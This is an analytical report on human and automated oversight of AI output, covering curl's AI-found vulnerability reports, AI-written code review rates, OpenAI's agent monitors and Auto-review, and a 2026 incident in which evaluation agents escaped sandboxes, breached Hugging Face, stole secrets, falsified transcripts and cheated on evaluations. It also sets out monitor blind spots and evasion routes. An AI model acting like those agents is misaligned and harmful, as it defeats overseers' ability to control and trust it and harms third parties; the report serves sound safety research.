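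Curl could not ignore minor flaws. Vulnerabilities are numbered in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses to register a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it. The project has instead raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, by November 2026 it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as its bug bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025.

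### Checking what AI systems find

Some of the reports come from AI developers' own scans. In May 2026, the curl team examined five flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had labelled as confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that after several hours the team confirmed one, which it rated low in severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

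In November, curl received a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email after joining OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open source projects. Stenberg spread them over several days to avoid overloading the team. The table compares the team's verdicts on them with those on other reports from 2026.

| Reports | Number | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
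|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| Typical reports earlier in 2026 | – | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |

The last figure in the bottom row is what remains after subtracting the other two, which Stenberg gave at different times of the year. The three rows are not strictly comparable because curl had raised its standard by November. The first row is based on only five reports.

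OSS Scanner usually found real problems but overestimated how serious they were. In one case, it also had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who accepted the patches without reading them would have made curl less secure.

The team fixed problems more slowly than they were found. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix, and 11 of those problems were still open when Stenberg described the batch. The team had not yet analysed another 23 ordinary bugs that came with the batch. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Stenberg was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed so minor.

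One serious finding complicates that judgement. In *Category Archives*, the security section of his blog, Stenberg describes a flaw that an Anthropic employee found with OSS Scanner and reported on 15 September. The flaw could have let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, though he thought a successful attack was unlikely. The team confirmed it within hours and released the next version of curl after six weeks instead of eight. A project that turned away AI-written reports to save time would also turn away reports like this one.

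Curl is a single, heavily tested program, so the share of findings its team confirms may be a poor guide to what the same tools find elsewhere. It is also uncertain whether the high volume of reports will last. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that his project was clearing old bugs, some more than ten years old, and that he expected fewer reports afterwards. Stenberg is less hopeful, because programmers add new flaws as they fix old ones, and each time curl announces a repair, other researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes.

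### Code changes from colleagues and their agents

In the third queue, the submitter and the reviewer often work for the same company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The officer chose to measure output by merged pull requests per engineer. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

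The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

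| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore did more reviewing in total but covered a smaller share of the changes. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Each change that people reviewed probably received less attention, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month.

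The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could do without much of the human review it used to have. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because more lenient review would also let more changes merge.

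Changes that did get careful human review took longer to merge. In 2026, the slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from first edit to merge, compared with about 63 before the surge. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to merge after a person first reviewed them. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful human review. He and his colleagues regard the company as a near-ideal case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and let developers choose when to start using them.

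*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. It later fell below 30%, or to 40% when only repositories active throughout the study are counted.

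Open source projects seem to handle AI-written changes faster than the company did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than people's, though those from four of the agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents may have received smaller and better-defined tasks, whereas He and colleagues adjusted for size. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

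### Which growth comes from adversaries

A security queue can grow because attackers adapt, because people submit a lot of careless work, or because people find real flaws. Only the first is adversarial pressure in the strict sense, because it requires someone who wants a harmful item to get through. Most of curl's extra reports, and the company's extra code, can be explained without assuming that anyone had that aim.

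Curl's careless reporters are a borderline case of adaptive adversaries. They adapted to the rules for getting a reward by no longer declaring AI use once it counted against them, opening new accounts after bans and, according to Stenberg, quoted by LWN, trying to make whatever they had found look critical. However, a false report that got past the team would have wasted time and money without putting a flaw into curl, and a reporter who doesn't understand the code can do little to make a false claim pass testing.

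The main reason to expect automated triage to handle the many careless reports is that a program could run a report's demonstration, compare its claim with the documentation and group duplicates before anyone reads them. Three of the five Mythos findings failed because the documentation already covered them, which an automated check might have caught. Stenberg says that reports now often include a working demonstration, so a tool would often have something to test.

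Real discoveries are harder to handle because triage can't discard them. A perfect filter that removed everything except vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs would have cut curl's typical queue in 2026 by about 41%, but the OSS Scanner batch by only 9%. As reports improve, maintainers' work shifts from rejecting claims to repairing code. Automated tools can still help if they write sound patches, or if maintainers use them to scan their own code before release, leaving less for outsiders to find. For now, the patches need human review, and the tools are poor at judging severity.

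Automated review already handles much of the growth in code, and honest colleagues have little reason to look for its weaknesses. But someone who wanted to plant a flaw would benefit from this reliance on automation, particularly in open source projects where maintainers approve changes from people they barely know with little scrutiny. Stable revert rates would be weak evidence that no one had planted a flaw, because developers revert a harmful change only after somebody notices it.

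## AI developers' records of automated monitoring

AI developers also use coding agents on their own software, and they have to consider that an agent might misbehave as well as make mistakes. OpenAI has published some figures on how it monitors its agents and how often a person gets involved.

### What OpenAI's internal monitor passes to people

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a monitor that runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It looks for misalignment, behaviour that departs from what the company and the user intended. The monitor reads everything an agent saw and did on each task, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

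Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories, of which about 1,000, or between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, went to human reviewers. Many of those came from red-teaming, so the number of real cases was smaller.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a hypothetical AI developer based on public documents, where tens of cases a week reach human review. OpenAI's figure works out to about 46 a week, but this match is weak confirmation because OpenAI's publications were among their sources. Carlucci and colleagues question whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code changes, and whether a 30-minute delay is short enough when agents act so quickly. Answering either question would require operating data that developers don't publish.

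### Why employees' reports can't establish the miss rate

OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, plus others that nobody had reported. The additional cases are good evidence that the monitor finds things people overlook. The overlap with employee reports is much weaker evidence that the monitor misses little, because employees report only what they notice, and the monitor probably catches the same obvious cases.

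Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 trajectories, 100 of them blatantly, and employees report 20 of the blatant ones. A monitor that catches every blatant case and a tenth of the subtle ones would flag all 20 reported cases and still miss 81% of the misbehaviour. Even if the 20 reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, flagging all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

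OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. This weakens an argument for the monitor that was reasonable in March, that an agent planning to hide something would probably reveal the plan in its chain of thought.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having people read a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many were missed. For OpenAI's monitor, that sample would have to be very large. If the monitor had cleared 20 million trajectories and people found nothing wrong in a random 3,000, it could have missed up to 20,000 cases. To show that it missed at most 1,000, the number sent to people, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 trajectories and find nothing wrong. At 10 minutes each, that would take about 15 people five months.

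Reviewers could save time by reading more of the suspicious trajectories, but they would have to weight the results to match real traffic. Suppose the monitor scores 1% of the 20 million trajectories as borderline. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find 20 bad ones, then read 2,000 of the rest and find none. Without weighting, 20 bad trajectories in 4,000 would suggest 100,000 misses. With weighting, the estimate is 2,000, because the borderline group contains only 200,000 trajectories. The remaining 19.8 million could still contain up to about 30,000 more misses, so this method works best when most misses fall in the borderline group.

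A monitor also misses any misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't cover. In March, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That summer, one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the monitoring from inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's estimate that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. The two companies' figures don't necessarily conflict, because METR's may include agents that OpenAI's coding figure left out. But if coverage was 75% and misbehaviour was evenly spread, a monitor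 with 95% recall on the traffic it covered would catch only about 71% of all misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators check how many flagged trajectories a developer's filters discard before a reviewer sees them, and how quickly people review the rest. A short queue for human review can mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the filters discard too much.

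### Approving actions before they run

OpenAI's monitor examines an agent's work afterwards. In April 2026 the company also released Auto-review, which judges some actions by its coding agent, Codex, before they happen, much as Anthropic's auto mode does. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and what it can connect to. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies it based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect.

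In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give what they call an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

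Manual approval would have shown users 720 prompts instead of three. But many users were already avoiding prompts. Some had switched to a mode with no sandbox, and a sizable minority at OpenAI had written rules that let a broad class of commands run without approval. For users who had turned off every prompt, Auto-review adds a check and occasionally a question. Three questions are also easier to read properly than 720, although each probably needs more thought, because Auto-review has already rejected the action and Codex hasn't found another way.

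Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic test cases of overeagerness, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. If it catches the same share in real traffic, and all seven denials in the snapshot were correct, it let through about 75 harmful actions per million, or one for every four questions that reached a user.

Recall also depends on what counts as harm. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those ratings.

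In a test of how often it interrupts users needlessly, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a set of requests from March that users had approved. Some of its denials may have been correct, because users can approve dangerous requests. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or it could act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor. The 90.3% figure doesn't apply to such a model, because it concerns overeager agents, which aren't trying to deceive anyone. Trębacz and colleagues recommend complementary methods such as monitoring the chain of thought, which is part of what the internal monitor does.

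OpenAI now requires Auto-review for all internal use of Codex. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company updated it in October after two incidents in which agents weakened safety monitoring and no automatic check stopped them.

### A model withdrawn and restored

A check that evaluates each action separately can approve every step of a plan that nobody would approve as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a point at which earlier models had given up, and then published the results on GitHub, following the instructions of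 the public benchmark it was working on.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. After several such incidents, the company paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The company decided when to withdraw the model and when to bring it back, but users decide what happens to individual sessions. When the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

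Users know best what they asked for, but they also want the work finished, and a session may contain hours or days of activity. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly adopted the method their agent favoured, so users may tend to accept a model's account of what it was doing. Pausing the session at least prevents further harm while they review it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It has also been tuning the safeguards, which were deliberately cautious at first, to interrupt users less. Fewer interruptions mean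 fewer decisions for humans, but without a measured miss rate it is hard to know whether more misbehaviour also gets through.

### More automated stages before a person

By October 2026, OpenAI had placed several automated stages between an agent and a human responder. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation.

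According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This sample can reveal what the probes miss only if the reviewing model recognises it. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to that model, so the sample provides no check for coding agents. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its evaluation methods. These audits could establish the miss rate if people read randomly selected traffic without seeing the automated verdicts.

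The new system can bring in a human reviewer quickly. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the internet during training in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody has published an independent validation of this replay.

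### The objection to DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concludes that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

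The claim about stealth depends on effective human oversight, because a poorly monitored model doesn't need to hide. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, and assumes that AI systems will face oversight at least as strong.

Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind doesn't specify how this oversight would work, including the reviewers' roles, who can approve an action, how cases are escalated, how quickly someone can intervene and how to shut the system down. They also argue that AI systems work faster and at greater scale than employees, and may produce more than people can realistically review.

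Ordinary oversight has failed even with human employees. In 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. If the losses built up evenly, a check with a 30-minute delay would have raised the alarm after the firm had lost about $300 million.

Barrett and colleagues don't measure the model's output or the reviewers' capacity, and without operational details from DeepMind they had little basis for estimating them. OpenAI's records support their point about volume, since no plausible team could read tens of millions of trajectories in five months. But people don't need to read every trajectory if an automated monitor does and rarely misses anything serious. Whether human oversight is adequate then depends mostly on the monitor's miss rate.

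DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version contains no reply. In its paper, DeepMind had acknowledged some of the same doubts, including that AI systems work faster than people and that economic pressure might weaken oversight, but it still expected the argument to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, in which case the missing details would matter much less.

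### Human decisions per item

The table compares how often OpenAI's systems involve a person.

| Arrangement | Items | Sent to a person | Per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitor, five months | tens of millions of trajectories | about 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Auto-review snapshot | 10,000 actions | 3 | 300 |
| Manual approval of the same actions | 10,000 actions | 720 | 72,000 |

The decline from manual approval to Auto-review is so large that it would remain even if the snapshot were considerably wrong. The monitor's figures are not directly comparable, because one trajectory can contain many actions and people were probably not reading most trajectories before. All these figures come from a company describing its own product or safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March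 2026)* (2026), but METR was assessing the risk from misaligned agents, which is a separate question from how many people watch them.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how long each case takes, as well as on the number of cases. OpenAI's 1,000 cases come to about nine per working day. These would take one person less than half an hour a day at three minutes per case, but would need about five people working six hours a day at three hours per case.

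Response time may affect staffing more than the number of cases does. Keeping one responder on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, even if there are no alerts. Upkeep adds hours, and users also spend time answering Auto-review's questions or examining a paused session.

The outside reviewers disclosed more about their own labour. Six people spent about four person-months in total reviewing DeepMind's safety case. Two people spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, which also took time from the dozen or so OpenAI employees they interviewed. OpenAI was already changing the system they tested.

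## Case reports of incidents and corrupted evaluations

Counts like OpenAI's show how many cases reach people but not what people do with them. Readers can follow individual alerts in the reports on an attack in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents running on two of the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had looked into a correct alert about similar behaviour and let the test continue.

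### The scorer that the agents expected

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on an internal server for software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages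 and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, gaining administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloading four private code repositories.

The attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the flags without solving the tasks. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, and fail any agent that had cheated. They searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how to get past the scorer.

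OpenAI had not installed any such check, so the agents had adapted to one that didn't exist. Its scorer would have passed any agent that submitted the right flag, however the agent had obtained it, and so would have recorded false successes. Adding a transcript reader to the scorer would address this problem, but it would also give future agents a real reason to falsify their transcripts.

A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

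### Which alerts fired and who read them

OpenAI describes three automated alerts and one earlier observation by its staff.

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No action reported |
| 27 June | Automated alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
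| 5 July | Automated alert after the package server failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server and took it offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Automated alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June was one that OpenAI failed to act on. People read the software's alert and correctly identified the evaluation and the message board behind it, but decided that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasons, but a better detector would not have changed the decision, because the existing one had already worked.

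Responders found a message board eight days before the server failed in July. OpenAI says that when the server failed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The company repaired the flaw that had given agents control of the server, but after the restart the agents found another way to communicate and soon regained internet access.

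OpenAI's account contains no alert from the days of the attack, 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI's staff thus connected the two cases nine days after the first breach, while investigating a different one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the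 attack on 21 July.

This chronology comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report gives a start date of 26 June, though nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July or later. They therefore didn't examine why on-call staff let the June run continue, which was probably the most important human decision in the case.

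### How three people reviewed 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between late July and mid-August. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

Their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Three people reading six hours each workday would need about 14 years to read them all.

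The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran twelve searches of the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to delete messages. They rated each finding from 1 to 5 and wrote reports on the most notable ones. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, which was also too much to read. The investigators had no time to use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

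The investigators themselves read many messages from the board and selected passages from transcripts. An analysis agent had picked out most of these passages, but the investigators also read some at random. They checked their reconstructed times for the agents' actions by asking OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and found their estimates accurate to within a few minutes.

They also had to check whether they had all the relevant records. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked messages from the board at random and tried to identify the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

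OpenAI then provided almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With these, an analysis agent found the likely author of 99 out of 100 random messages. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of the activity missing from the set. The original plan, a single two-day visit, would have left them with less than a third of the evidence.

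### Falsified transcripts

Agents falsified part of the record in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. A transcript might show a different command from the one the computer ran, or output that the agent made up. The agents developed these techniques to fool the scorer they expected, and their reasoning contained very little about fooling people.

The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified entries. They discovered these entries on their third visit, while following up other findings, and then searched specifically for tampering. That search also missed several cases they knew about, so the true number is probably higher than the number it detected. If it detected 80% of the falsified transcripts, for instance, the set contains about 120.

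Every successful falsification the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognise. For example, one command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none. They also reasoned that agents probably would not have gone straight from crude tests to tampering that left no trace, so the search should have found some intermediate cases. This is plausible, but an imperfect search finds the crude cases first. A seeded-error test, using planted transcripts with falsifications that vary in how hard they are to detect, would have been stronger evidence.

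The two reports appear to disagree about which records the tampering affected. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because a falsified record can mislead an automated monitor in the same way as a human reviewer. The agents' written reasoning might still reveal the tampering, since the investigators found no sign that agents had tried to alter it.

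### An investigator related to the suspects

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and most or all of the rest ran on an unreleased research model of similar scale. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol might overlook or excuse behaviour it would engage in itself. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected any, and they warn that reading about agents working together could have made it more likely to collude.

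The investigators found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The analysis agents also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

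The investigators reply that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The 14-year estimate supports them. But this argument justifies using some AI system, not necessarily this one. A model from another developer would have provided a more independent reading, although OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential transcripts. Two unrelated models could still make the same mistakes, but the cases where they disagreed would have helped three busy people decide what to read themselves.

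The objection also affects some findings more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents comes largely from a text search for agents that had used the board, which required little judgement. The count of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of what each agent was doing. Conclusions about why agents joined the attack, or whether they meant to deceive people, depend most on the model's choice of examples and deserve the least confidence.

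### One model with three scores

In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack, cheating spoiled an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR also calculated the result by counting those runs as successes, and by leaving them out. The middle column of the table shows a made-up example in which a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

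| Treatment of cheating | Success in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours |

In the example, the same ten runs put the model below, at or above the 50% mark, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have found cheating easier. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating discards some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer points out. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The two higher ones also far exceed the length of the longest tasks in the test, which take a person about a day.

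An automated scorer can't resolve this, because the estimates differ in what people decide to count. People also have to define cheating, which is hard because, as OpenAI notes in its incident report, developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. An LLM judge can apply a definition to thousands of runs, with the kinds of error described earlier, but people have to settle the borderline cases. Their decisions matter a lot when cheating is common. If the judge in the example missed one of the four cheating runs, METR's usual method would give a success rate of 40% instead of 30%.

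As with other maintenance, the amount of this work depends more on how often models find new ways to cheat than on the number of runs. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

### How far one incident can be generalised

This single case is enough to disprove the general claim that a correct alert will prevent harm as long as a person reads it. It also shows that agents can get around a repair within days, since OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and the new message board was in use by the next evening.

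One case can't establish how often people make the wrong decision about an alert. The reports describe the alerts that preceded a disaster, but not the similar ones that staff dismissed correctly. If on-call staff had reviewed 500 such alerts that spring and 499 were harmless, letting the June run continue may have been a reasonable decision with a bad outcome. If they had reviewed only five, the decision would be harder to defend. OpenAI could publish the number of alerts its staff reviewed without revealing anything about its models.

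It is also uncertain how typical the conditions were. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. But several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Other companies' agents have also done so.

The case also does not show that OpenAI needed more reviewers, because a larger team might not have helped with either of two problems. In June, people read the alert, but no rule or person required them to stop the run. In the days before the attack, OpenAI had too little automated monitoring, because the monitor that read its agents' reasoning was mainly for internal coding work and not for research tests like this one.

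### What changed for staff

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. When the monitor pages staff, they now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff need a reason to let an agent continue instead of a reason to stop it. Staff would have had to stop the June run because responders had confirmed that the agents were doing something nobody intended. If the page had taken 30 minutes to arrive and the decision 30 more, staff would have paused the 19 July runs by about 13:00 UTC, before the first theft of stored secrets that day at 14:43. But the rule will also interrupt harmless research, and staff who have to halt a colleague's experiment several times a week may become quicker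 to dismiss alerts as false.

OpenAI doesn't report how many people it has assigned to answer these pages. It is building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers, which would remove a human decision when people are slowest to respond.

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers, or about 4% of its workforce, to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. That is more people than the 91 reviewers in the worked example, but much of their work is probably building and repairing systems rather than reviewing. The timing alone doesn't prove that the Hugging Face attack prompted the move.

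METR wants outside investigation to become a regular part of the response to such incidents. The day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, it had published a description of what an independent investigation could examine. OpenAI's terms left out three of the topics:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
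- how training had produced the behaviour

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that investigators should ask whether training might suppress the evidence of worse misbehaviour. That question applies to OpenAI, which plans to train its models against each kind of misbehaviour it found. If alerts fell after that training, the fall would be as hard to interpret as the drop in flags for GPT-6 Astra.

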